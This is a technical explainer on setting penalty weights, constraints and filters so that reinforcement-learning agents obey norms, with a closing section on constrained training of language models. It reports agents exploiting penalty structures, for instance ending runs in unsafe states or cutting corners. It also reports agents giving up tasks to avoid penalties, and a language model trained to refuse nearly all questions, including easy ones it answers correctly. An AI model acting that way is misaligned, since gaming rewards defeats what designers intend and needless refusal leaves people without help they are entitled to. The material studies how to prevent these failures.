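Whether the penalty applies per event or per step also affects what an agent does during a violation. Suppose a robot must keep off a lawn. Crossing the whole lawn takes ten steps and gains 10 points of task reward, while cutting a corner takes two steps and gains 5. Without discounting, a penalty of 11 per event deters both. A penalty of 1.1 per step totals 11 for the full crossing but only 2.2 for the corner, so the robot still cuts the corner. Deterring that takes a penalty of more than 2.5 per step, which raises the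 total penalty for the full crossing above 25.

Penalizing each event creates a different problem. A robot that has slid onto the lawn by accident has already lost its 11 points and loses nothing more by staying, so it may as well finish the crossing. If it would have to step onto the lawn again later, it even has a reason to stay there. Under a penalty per step, it has a reason to leave quickly. A designer can penalize both the entry and each step, so that even a short violation loses a substantial number of points and a longer one loses more. The total from a penalty per step also depends on how the simulator divides time, so doubling the number of steps per second doubles the total for the same behaviour.

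Taking away reward on every step, even the small amount designers often use to encourage speed, gives the agent a reason to end the run early. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that loses 1 for every move. The run ends when the agent reaches either a safe goal two moves away or an unsafe state one move away. If the agent loses no more for entering the unsafe state than for any other move, it goes there, because it loses 1 instead of 2. The loss for entering must exceed 2 for the agent to prefer the goal. If the last move to the goal failed half the time and the agent had to repeat it, the safe route would take three moves on average, and the loss would have to exceed 3.

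Their general formula for a sufficient penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

D is the largest average number of steps that any policy which eventually finishes takes to end the run. K, which measures how much control the agent has, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. It equals 1 in a fully predictable world. In the two-move example, the formula correctly gives (0 − (−1)) × 2 / 1 = 2.

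Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty fails, but this is true only in the worst case. If the safe goal were nearer than the unsafe state, the agent would head for the goal even without a penalty.

D and K are hard to measure directly. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest values it currently assigns to any state.

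### Treating each norm as a separate objective

Bounds of this kind have to cover the worst case. A designer who knows the environment in full can instead compute the smallest sufficient weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, do this by keeping the task reward and the ethical rewards separate. Each policy then has a list of values, one for each objective, and the weights are applied only at the end.

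Their example is a game in which an agent finds garbage blocking its way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 and every other step earns −1. Throwing the garbage at another agent breaks a norm and counts −10, while putting it in a bin counts +10 as a praiseworthy act. A single weight multiplies both ethical rewards. Three policies are each best for some range of weights:

| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Weights for which it is best |
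|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Obeys the norm but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The break-even rule gives the first boundary. Throwing the garbage gains 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.40, and a weight of 0.24 scales the −10 to a matching penalty of 2.4. The second boundary depends on the praise for using the bin, not on the norm. Using the bin gives up another 1.68 of task value for a praise value of 2.4, so it needs a weight of 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recommend a weight just above 0.7 because they want the agent to use the bin. A designer who cared only about the norm could use a weight just above 0.24.

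The proof that a large enough weight exists assumes that at least one policy is ethical, meaning that it obeys every norm and does as much praiseworthy good as possible. If some other policy is best at the current weight, raising the weight eventually makes that policy worse than the ethical one. There are finitely many policies to consider, so the designer can use the largest weight that any of them requires.

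*Instilling Moral Value Alignment by Means of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) replaces the penalty of 10 with −1 for each norm broken and obtains a weight of 7 in the same game. The last step is also simpler, because with one task value and one combined ethical value, the designer only needs to compare the most ethical policy with the runner-up. The smallest weight is the difference in their task values divided by the difference in their ethical values, here 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning settled on using the bin within 1,500 episodes.

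### Computing every policy that could be best

To apply this to several norms, the designer first needs a list of candidate policies. The designer can ignore most policies, because they are not best for any set of weights. The remaining policies make up the convex hull.

Convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, finds them all. Ordinary value iteration assigns each state a number, the best return available from there, and repeatedly updates it from the numbers of the states that can follow. Convex hull value iteration assigns each state a set of lists instead, with one list of values for each candidate policy. It updates a state as follows:

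1. For each action, it takes the sets belonging to the possible next states, multiplies them by the discount factor, and combines them according to the probability of each state.
2. It adds the immediate rewards for that action, with one entry for the task and one for each norm.
3. It merges the results for all actions into one set and discards every list that is not best for any weights.

The algorithm repeats these updates until the sets stop changing. Like ordinary value iteration, it needs the probability of every transition. A designer may know these probabilities for a small simulator but rarely for a real street.

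No fixed set of weights makes a policy outside the hull optimal. Suppose one policy breaks a norm twice and earns 100, another breaks it once and earns 40, and a third never breaks it and earns 0. The middle policy beats the third only if the penalty per violation is below 40, and it beats the first only if the penalty is above 60. No penalty meets both conditions, so the middle policy is never the best, even if the designer thinks one violation is a fair compromise.

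Trying different weights can therefore find only policies on the hull, as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out. This limitation does not affect a designer who wants a strict ranking of norms.

### Ranking the norms and solving for the weights

Under a strict ranking, no amount of compliance with a lower norm makes up for a violation of a higher one. The designer keeps the policies that do best on the top norm, then the ones among those that do best on the second, and so on. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, prove that the convex hull always contains a policy that is best under this ranking, and that some set of positive weights makes that policy optimal. In their version, the ranking also includes the task, which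 can take any position except first.

The size of the penalty depends on the task's rank relative to the norm. If the delivery robot's norm ranked above its task, the winning policy would be to stay at home, because even the lawful route breaks the norm one time in ten. The method would then return a penalty above 800. A designer who wants the parcels delivered has to excuse the accidents or add a higher-ranked duty to deliver.

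Once the winning policy is known, the last step is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which a computer minimises a sum subject to a list of inequalities. Let V* be the winner's list of values, V the list for any other policy on the hull, and w the list of weights, with the task's weight fixed at 1. The program finds

the smallest r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

such that w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every other policy, and every rᵢ is above zero

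Here rᵢ is the penalty weight of norm i, and w · V is the policy's weighted total value. Each inequality applies the break-even rule to one rival policy. The small margin ε prevents ties.

For example, suppose a merchant's first duty is to reach the market on time and its second is to stay out of dangerous areas. One dangerous area blocks the only road. With invented numbers and no discounting, the hull contains three policies:

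| Policy | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses one dangerous area and arrives on time | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Crosses two and arrives on time with more goods | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Stays near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy wins under the ranking. Let a be the penalty for missing the deadline and b the penalty for entering a dangerous area, and set ε to 1. The two inequalities are

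40 − b ≥ 90 − 2b + 1, so b ≥ 51

40 − b ≥ −a + 1, so a ≥ b − 39

The smallest weights are therefore b = 51 and a = 12. The more important norm has the smaller penalty because the task reward already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market, so the penalty only has to make up the difference. A designer therefore can't tell from the ranking of the norms alone which penalty must be larger.

Raising only one weight as a precaution can also be a mistake. If a is 12 and b is raised to 60, crossing one dangerous area is worth −20 and staying near home is worth −12, so the merchant stays near home and breaks its most important norm. If the designer wants a larger safety margin, it is better to increase ε and solve the program again. An ε of 10 gives b = 60 and a = 30, which puts the best option ten points ahead of both alternatives.

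Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy ground. They ranked safety first, comfort second and the task last. The hull contained 14 policies. Each violation counted −10 in its ethical objective, and the program weighted the two ethical objectives at 0.75 and 0.55, so the penalties were 7.5 and 5.5. The car learned to avoid all violations, and its task value was 6, compared with 10 for a car that ignored both norms. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the car's behaviour changes with the ranking.

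### Ordered normative restraining bolts

In their 2025 follow-up, Neufeld and colleagues apply the same method to normative restraining bolts. The designer supplies the labels, the violation conditions and a ranking, and the software computes the penalties. They call this combination an ordered normative restraining bolt. The table shows the weights it produced for the merchant.

| Norms | Computed weights | What the trained merchant did |
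|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; below that, stay out of dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the second |
| Stay out of dangerous areas; unload if attacked in one | 2.9 and 67.7 | Unloaded in the first area and avoided the second |
| Do not extract wood, with a later permission | 88.1, refunded in full under the permission | Left the first tree, used the second, then obeyed the ban |

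With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Adding the higher-ranked deadline ended the circling. The higher norm received the smaller weight, as in the invented example. The other computed weights are lower than those Neufeld and colleagues had found by trial and error, which were 5 and 120 for the second pair and 100 for the wood.

Every policy that is optimal under the computed weights provably respects the ranking of the norms, with violations of each norm measured by their expected discounted number. Without a ranking, this guarantee would require a policy that does best on every norm at once, and no such policy exists when norms conflict.

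Discounting weakens this guarantee somewhat. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 0.96 of a violation, so the agent would rather commit both than commit one immediately. The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy. Because the weights are the smallest that work, the optimal policy may score only slightly higher than one that breaks a norm, and a modest error in the agent's learned estimates could lead it to rank the norm-breaking policy first.

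The agent learns a separate estimate Q for each norm and one for the task, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these estimates. The designer can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero, and on again by restoring the weight. The delayed permission to extract wood worked this way. Changing the set of norms may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the convex hull. However, if the agent learned its estimates while following the old policy, they predict the rewards of continuing to follow that policy, so they may not lead the agent to the best policy for the new set of norms.

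### The cost of exact weights

Computing the weights 15.5 and 57.5, for two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. A laptop with 16 GB was enough for the other weights in the table. Computing the convex hull takes up nearly all of the time and memory. In the worst case, the hull contains one entry for every possible policy, and an agent with seven actions and ten states has about 282 million policies. Each norm's automaton also multiplies the number of states.

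Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how the time grows in an artificial grid world with seven positions in each dimension and one dimension per objective:

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Part of the increase comes from the larger number of states, but the time grew faster than the number of states at every step. Picking the winning policy and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives. A designer who has computed the hull can therefore try different rankings with almost no further computation. If the environment is too large to compute the hull, designers have to find weights by trial and error or let the training process adjust them.

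## Choosing between a fixed penalty, an adjustable one and a separate limit

When an environment is too large for a designer to calculate exact penalty weights, the designer can set an acceptable number of violations instead of guessing the weights, and let the penalty weight rise during training until the agent stays within that number. The designer can also keep violations out of the reward, either by estimating them separately and giving that estimate priority over the task, or by blocking forbidden actions before the agent can take them. Some of these methods can produce behaviour that no fixed penalty can.

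### What a fixed weight cannot do

Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from, and the designer will accept an average of at most half a violation per run.

| Policy | Task reward | Average violations | Total with penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 − λ |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 4 − 0.5λ |

No fixed weight λ makes the agent choose C, because C beats B only if λ is below 8 and beats A only if λ is above 12. This happens because C lies below the upper convex hull of reward plotted against violations. If λ is below 10, the agent chooses A and exceeds the limit, and if it is above 10, the agent chooses B and earns nothing.

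An agent that can choose at random can do even better. If it follows A in half of its runs and B in the other half, it earns 5 and commits 0.5 violations on average, the best possible result under the limit. But no fixed weight forces the agent to mix the two. At a weight of exactly 10, the mix is worth the same as A or B alone, so the agent loses nothing by always following A.

### A limit with an adjustable weight

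A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement-learning problem with explicit limits. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) formulates it as maximizing the agent's expected task reward while keeping the expected total of each cost k at or below a limit dₖ. Here, each cost is the number of times the agent breaks one norm.

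The Lagrangian method turns these limits into penalties that change during training. The agent maximizes its task reward minus the weighted violations, as before. After each batch of runs, the training program updates every weight:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(vₖ − dₖ))

vₖ is the average number of violations of norm k in the batch, and η is a step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, but never drops below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price of violation.

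In the example, suppose the limit is 0.5, the step size is 0.6, the starting weight is 0, and the agent finds its best policy before each update. The agent starts with A, so the weight rises by 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 with each update. After 34 updates the weight is 10.2, and the agent switches to B. The weight then falls to 9.9, and the agent returns to A. It continues to alternate between the two.

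The agent now follows the half-and-half mix on average, but when training stops it ends up with either A or B. To get the mix, the designer has to either save both policies and pick one at random before each run, or train an agent that randomizes its own actions and also make the weight change more steadily.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel say such swings occur because the weight accumulates past excesses. By the time violations fall to the limit, the weight can be higher than necessary, and it then pushes violations well below the limit before it decreases. Their method adds one term that responds to the current excess and another to how fast violations are changing. It gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. However, *Sauté RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between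 this method and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

A limit on the average safety cost can also leave some runs with very high costs. *Sauté RL* includes a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. Under the method of Stooke and colleagues, the average safety cost during training was 13.7, but one run in ten had a cost of at least 48 and one in a hundred at least 83. Without any safety method, the corresponding figures were 19.9, 52 and 68, so only the one-in-a-hundred figure was lower. The Sauté method adds the agent's remaining allowance to what it observes. Its average safety cost was 0.22, and at least 99 per cent of runs had no safety cost. Its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the method of Stooke and colleagues.

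### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that designers should state any non-negotiable requirement as a limit. One reason is that, as with policy C, there may be no weight that produces the best solution within the limit. Fixed weights are also slow to tune, because designers can't tell from a weight what level of violations it will produce. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find a weight that would cut a small neural network to half its connections.

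They also argue that fixed weights make it easier to relax a requirement unnoticed. If a designer raises a limit from zero violations to five, anyone can see that the rule is now looser. Lowering a weight from 12 to 9 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

In one experiment, a simple classifier learned to sort 400 points into two classes of equal size. It also had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70 per cent, which forces some mistakes because only half of the points belong to that class. The same 20 numbers served as fixed weights and as step sizes for an adjustable weight. No fixed weight gave exactly 70 per cent. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54 per cent, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75 per cent. The adjustable weight reached 70 per cent with 15 of the 20 step sizes. At that level the classifier sorted 84 per cent of the points correctly,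 compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight of 2.15.

The two classifiers in that comparison reached different levels, and overshooting the target reduces accuracy. The adjustable weight settled at 1.83, between two of the fixed weights tested, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. The experiment shows that a limit is easier to meet when training targets it directly, but it does not rule out that a fixed weight could also have met it. It also involved classification, where the program does not have to learn from the consequences of its own actions.

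Ramirez and colleagues do not object to a fixed weight that applies only to the excess over a limit. In the example, the agent would then maximize

task reward − λ × max(0, average violations − 0.5)

C is within the limit, so it keeps its full value of 4, and A is worth less than that when λ is above 12. If the agent can randomize, any λ above 10 makes the half-and-half mix the best choice. However, the excess depends on the average over many runs, so the program cannot subtract it from the reward in each run. If C commits one violation in half of its runs and none in the rest, penalizing each run for its own excess would subtract 0.5λ whenever a violation occurred, which is a fixed penalty again.

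### Task rewards without an upper bound

Alcaraz objects to any trade-off between penalties and task reward, because if the task reward has no upper bound, the agent may always find a reward large enough to justify a violation. A penalty of one million would not deter a trading agent that could earn two million by breaking a rule. Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. Doing so would cancel losses as well as profits, and a second violation would make no further difference.

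The objection does not apply if rewards are bounded. If the reward on each step is always between r_min and r_max, changing policy can gain the agent at most (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100. Rewards are bounded in any environment with finitely many states and actions, so some finite penalty weight is large enough whenever some policy complies with the norms.

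The penalty weight needed to deter violations may be very large. If a policy breaks the norm in only one run in a thousand and gains 100 by taking that risk, the weight must exceed 100,000 to deter it. A designer who cannot bound the task reward in advance can cap it, but the agent will then have no reason to earn more than the cap.

### Ranking violations above the task

Ranked selection, the basis of violation counting, avoids this problem by never adding penalties to task rewards. For each action, the agent estimates future task reward, Q_R(s, a), and future violations, Q_V(s, a), with each violation counted as −1. Among the actions with the highest Q_V, it chooses the one with the highest Q_R.

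Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies minimize violations. Counting each violation as −50 instead of −1 multiplies every Q_V by 50, so the order of the actions stays the same. A penalty can still be too small when the agent adds it to the task reward. Neufeld's weighted version of the method multiplies the penalty by a separate weight, which has to be large enough.

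Strict ranking would select B in the example. A designer who accepts half a violation on average can instead let the agent consider every action with a Q_V of at least −0.5. If the agent commits to one policy at the start, B and C meet this threshold, A does not, and the agent chooses C for its higher task reward. The size of the punishment now matters again, because C would have a Q_V of −1 and fail too if each violation counted as −2. The threshold also covers only future violations, so an agent that has just broken the norm gets the full allowance again unless it keeps track of its past violations.

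Alcaraz considers such thresholds arbitrary and proposes a margin relative to the best available action. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and task rewards of 10, 15 and 20, respectively. Under strict ranking, the agent chooses the action worth 10. A margin of 0.3 also allows the action worth 15, so the agent chooses that one instead.

A margin also keeps tiny errors in the estimates from determining which of two nearly identical actions the agent chooses. But the agent applies the margin at every step, so a margin of 0.3 could allow up to three extra violations over ten steps. In Alcaraz's simulated taxi world, a taxi with a strict ranking earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. On another map, a taxi with a margin of 1 took a prohibited shortcut across the pavement, which the taxi with a strict ranking avoided.

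### Blocking forbidden actions

A filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Neufeld compared filters with penalties and ranked selection in a small version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-3 grid. Winning earned 500 points and eating the ghost earned 200, but a norm forbade eating it. The table shows the results of 1,000 test games for each agent.

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
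|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted penalty | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ranked selection | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, with a filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted penalty or ranked selection, with a filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted penalty and ranked selection led to the same policy, so the only benefit of ranking in this game was that it needed no weight. The filter stopped the violations but ruined the play of an agent that had learned to chase the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start. An agent trained with penalties plans around the norm, and the filter then catches most of its remaining mistakes. With both in place, the agent ate one ghost, by accident.

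A filter that looks only one step ahead may allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Alcaraz points out that when every available action is forbidden, an agent that has learned only about task reward cannot tell which action will lead to the fewest violations later.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, filter changes to the policy during training. Their norms set a minimum probability for an outcome, such as an 85 per cent chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. The algorithm starts with a policy that complies and goes through the states one by one. It changes the action in a state only if the new action increases the expected return and keeps the probability of compliance at or above the minimum.

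The algorithm provably ends with a policy that complies and that no single permitted change would improve. A better policy may still exist but require several changes at once, as happened in a test world with six states. Making some changes at random helped, but for the 85 per cent norm the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. It also needs to know the probability of every transition, which limits it to small or well-understood environments.

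### Constrained training of language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a limit on harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's preferences. Developers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximize helpfulness while limiting average harm. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers limit the average because keeping every possible response within the limit is too hard with neural networks. A model can therefore meet the limit and still give some harmful answers if its other answers bring the average down.

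Two later methods keep a limit on the average but enforce it differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed weight on the excess, so that the penalty does not weaken while the model is still over the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests the finished model's safety separately. In experiments on three small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters), this method produced safe models with high probability.

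Adjustable weights can also interact badly with GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (how widely the group's rewards vary). *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that the result depends on whether the program combines the penalties with the reward before or after this division.

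For example, suppose the task reward and the costs of two norms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. Their combined standard deviation is √3, or 1.73, so each has an effective weight of 1 / 1.73 = 0.58. If the program triples the first norm's weight, the combined standard deviation rises to √11, or 3.32. The first norm's effective weight then rises only to 0.90, and the effective weights of the task and the second norm fall to 0.30.

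Girgis and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each component separately before applying the weights. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their method kept behaviour closer to the limits without reducing task performance. But the penalty for one violation still depends on how common violations are in the group. If one answer in ten breaks the norm, it falls behind the compliant answers by 3.3 times the weight, compared with twice the weight if five do.

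Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adjustable penalties directly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained language-model agents to complete tasks within a stated budget of text, tool calls or steps, and tested eleven reward designs. The design that generally produced the best compliance gave a fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount, 1 for completing the task within budget and 0 for failing within budget, so exceeding the budget was always worse than giving up.

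A design that combined an adjustable weight with a penalty for the amount overspent came closest, on average, to the highest rate of success within budget. Lamb and colleagues gave each budget its own limit on how often the agent could overspend, because under a single limit an agent could often exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying within the generous ones.

### Matching the method to the norm

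A fixed weight suits a norm that an agent may break when necessary, provided people can say how much a violation matters compared with the task. For example, a delivery company may accept a late parcel if punctuality would require a long detour, and the weight determines how long the detour must be before lateness is acceptable. If the designer can describe in advance when a violation is justified, an exception in the violation condition is usually better than a low weight. A low weight on speeding would let an ambulance speed back to the garage as well as to an emergency.

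A limit with an adjustable weight is more suitable when people can say how often violations are acceptable but not how much each one matters. For example, a hospital might allow a robot to block a corridor on 1 per cent of its trips. The hospital should set separate limits for different wards, because under a single limit the robot could block the emergency ward often and make up for it by blocking other wards less.

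If the agent may never break a norm, a limit on average violations is suitable only if it is zero. The update can then only raise the penalty weight, which will keep rising if some violations are unavoidable. Ramirez and colleagues treat a weight that never stops growing as a sign that the agent cannot meet the limit. Ranked selection gives the norm priority without a weight, and a filter can block violations that are visible one step ahead, so combining them is a better choice where both are practical. But strict ranking would make a robot abandon a delivery to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a violation.

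## Why penalised agents stop acting, and how to prevent it

Inaction is when an agent avoids penalties by giving up its task. Sometimes the reward makes this the best policy, as when a penalty is above its upper limit or a reward for compliance makes stalling worthwhile. But agents also give up when the best policy is to do the task without violating norms, because they stop exploring before they find it.

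### How early penalties make waiting look best

An untrained agent acts roughly at random. A single action can break a norm, but finishing a task usually takes a long series of correct actions, so the agent receives many penalties before its first success.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world in which a newcomer joins a community with a norm that nobody states. The newcomer earns 10 for each of two goals and loses 0.1 per step, 20 per violation and 5 per collision. On each turn, it can move in one of four directions or wait. Suppose the norm allows movement only on even-numbered turns. Ignoring walls and collisions, three kinds of behaviour compare as follows over a run of up to 200 turns:

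| Behaviour | Violations | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random and reaches no goal | About 80 | About −1,620 |
| Waits throughout | 0 | −20 |
| Reaches both goals lawfully in 60 turns | 0 | 14 |

Lawful success is the best of the three, but a new learner has experienced only random movement and waiting. Waiting is far better than moving at random, so it learns to wait. After that, it gathers little evidence that could change what it does. Late in training, the learners in NormGym take a random action on 5 per cent of turns, which produces about eight random moves in 200 turns. These moves will seldom reach a goal, but about four of them will break this norm.

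Psychologists and economists call this bias the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner that avoids options it believes are bad will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the options it rates highly, but not its underestimates. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the learner tries the bad-looking option less often instead of avoiding it entirely, so a little continued exploration does not fully remove the bias.

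Penalties that the agent cannot control make the problem worse. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a game for measuring side effects, agents lost reward for any difference between the world's current and starting states. In worlds that also changed by chance, this penalty grew large soon after the start of each run and outweighed the task reward.

### What penalties did in NormGym

NormGym has 50 norms, which Li and colleagues made arbitrary so that no agent could know them in advance. Twelve restrict where agents may go or sit, eleven restrict how or when they may act, sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven govern the sharing of seats, doors and zones. The ten layouts represent places such as a café, a bank and a library, each with six to ten agents. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross visible to all the others appears beside it for one step.

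For each norm, Li and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), for one million steps in the café. They compared a plain network with a convolutional one, which is better suited to processing maps. They tested each network in three new runs in the café and three in a layout not used in training. In every test, the shortest route broke the norm. They also repeated the training without the penalties for violations and collisions.

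In the table, a run that reaches one of its two goals counts as half a task success. Lawful success requires reaching both goals with no violations.

| Network and layout | Task success without penalties | Task success with penalties | Lawful success without penalties | Lawful success with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, café | 100.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional, café | 98.3% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
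| Plain, unseen layouts | 23.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional, unseen layouts | 34.3% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The penalties removed most of the networks' ability to do the task in the café and added very little lawful behaviour. Lawful successes rose from 10 to 12 out of 150 runs for the plain network and from 13 to 19 out of 150 for the convolutional one. Li and colleagues trained each network only once per norm, so gains this small could be due to chance.

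A violation cancels the reward for both goals, so finishing lawfully always earns more reward than finishing unlawfully. It also earns more than waiting. Even so, the penalised networks waited on about 55 per cent of steps in the café, and in about a fifth of runs they only waited. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low task success. It is probably not the whole explanation, because in the other four-fifths of runs the agent moved at least once and still usually failed to finish.

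The results for different kinds of norm fit the explanation that early penalties make agents stop acting. Most norms about places penalise an agent only for entering certain squares, so a random agent seldom breaks them. In the café, the two networks reached task success rates of 39 and 56 per cent under the norms about places, but neither reached any goal under the norms about queues or about how or when to act.

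Missing information may also have contributed. One norm requires the agent to visit a zone before sitting, but the networks' input does not record whether it has done so. The input also gives the time only as the fraction of the run remaining, which makes it hard to tell odd turns from even ones.

The comparison does not separate the damage done by the norm penalty from that done by the collision penalty, because Li and colleagues removed both at once. An agent acting randomly in a crowded café collides often, so the collision penalty may have discouraged movement even under norms that the agent seldom broke.

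Li and colleagues also tried to get the penalised networks moving by adding 6 to the reward for each step closer to the current goal and subtracting 6 for each step away. In the café, task success rose to 39.0 per cent for the plain network and 54.7 per cent for the convolutional one. But lawful success rose only from 8.0 to 8.7 per cent for the plain network, and fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per cent for the convolutional one. Moving 20 squares towards a goal now earned 120, more than the total penalty for five violations, so the bonus made unlawful movement better than waiting but gave no information about which moves were lawful.

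### Language models in the same world

Li and colleagues tested language models differently. A model spent 200 steps in the café with a prompt that listed the rewards and penalties but not the norm. It wrote down its best guess at the norm as it went, and used its final guess in the tests.

| Model | Lawful success, café | Lawful success, unseen layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
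| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

None of these models stopped acting, although the prompt described the same penalties. They could already find their way to a goal, so they did not have to discover it through random movement. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm, since telling it the norm more than doubled its lawful success. Four smaller models had at most 3.3 per cent lawful success in the café. Human volunteers reached 88.0 per cent on 25 of the norms, counting only the best performance on each norm.

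The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It kept this hypothesis while observing 173 moves that broke the supposed rule and drew no sanction, and revised it only after incurring a penalty itself. Training a small model to choose lawful actions and to judge the actions of others raised its lawful success on norms it had not seen from 0 to 13.7 per cent.

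### How a language model learns to refuse

Language models can stop answering questions when they are trained with a penalty. To discourage made-up answers, some developers give a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the model is right with probability q, the expected reward for answering is q − λ(1 − q), so it should answer whenever q is above λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 4, it should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

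Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that training can instead teach a model to refuse nearly everything. Let p be the model's probability of answering a question. Each update changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)]

Here v is the log-odds of answering, v₀ is its value before training, and β is the strength of a standard term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so once the model almost always declines, the reward for good answers and the pull towards its old behaviour both have almost no effect.

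This does harm because all questions share the model's parameters, so penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. If it learned about each question separately, it would still learn to answer the easy ones, because the expression in brackets favours answering them. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of questions for which answering everything lost reward on average. On 500 held-out easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

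When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model (7 billion parameters) also collapsed within ten steps. It began answering again after more than 6,000 steps, but they ran this test only once.

Reducing the penalty may not help a model that has already collapsed, because GRPO divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. If only one attempt in a group of 16 contains an answer and that answer is wrong, its score is −√15, or about −3.9, whatever the size of the penalty λ.

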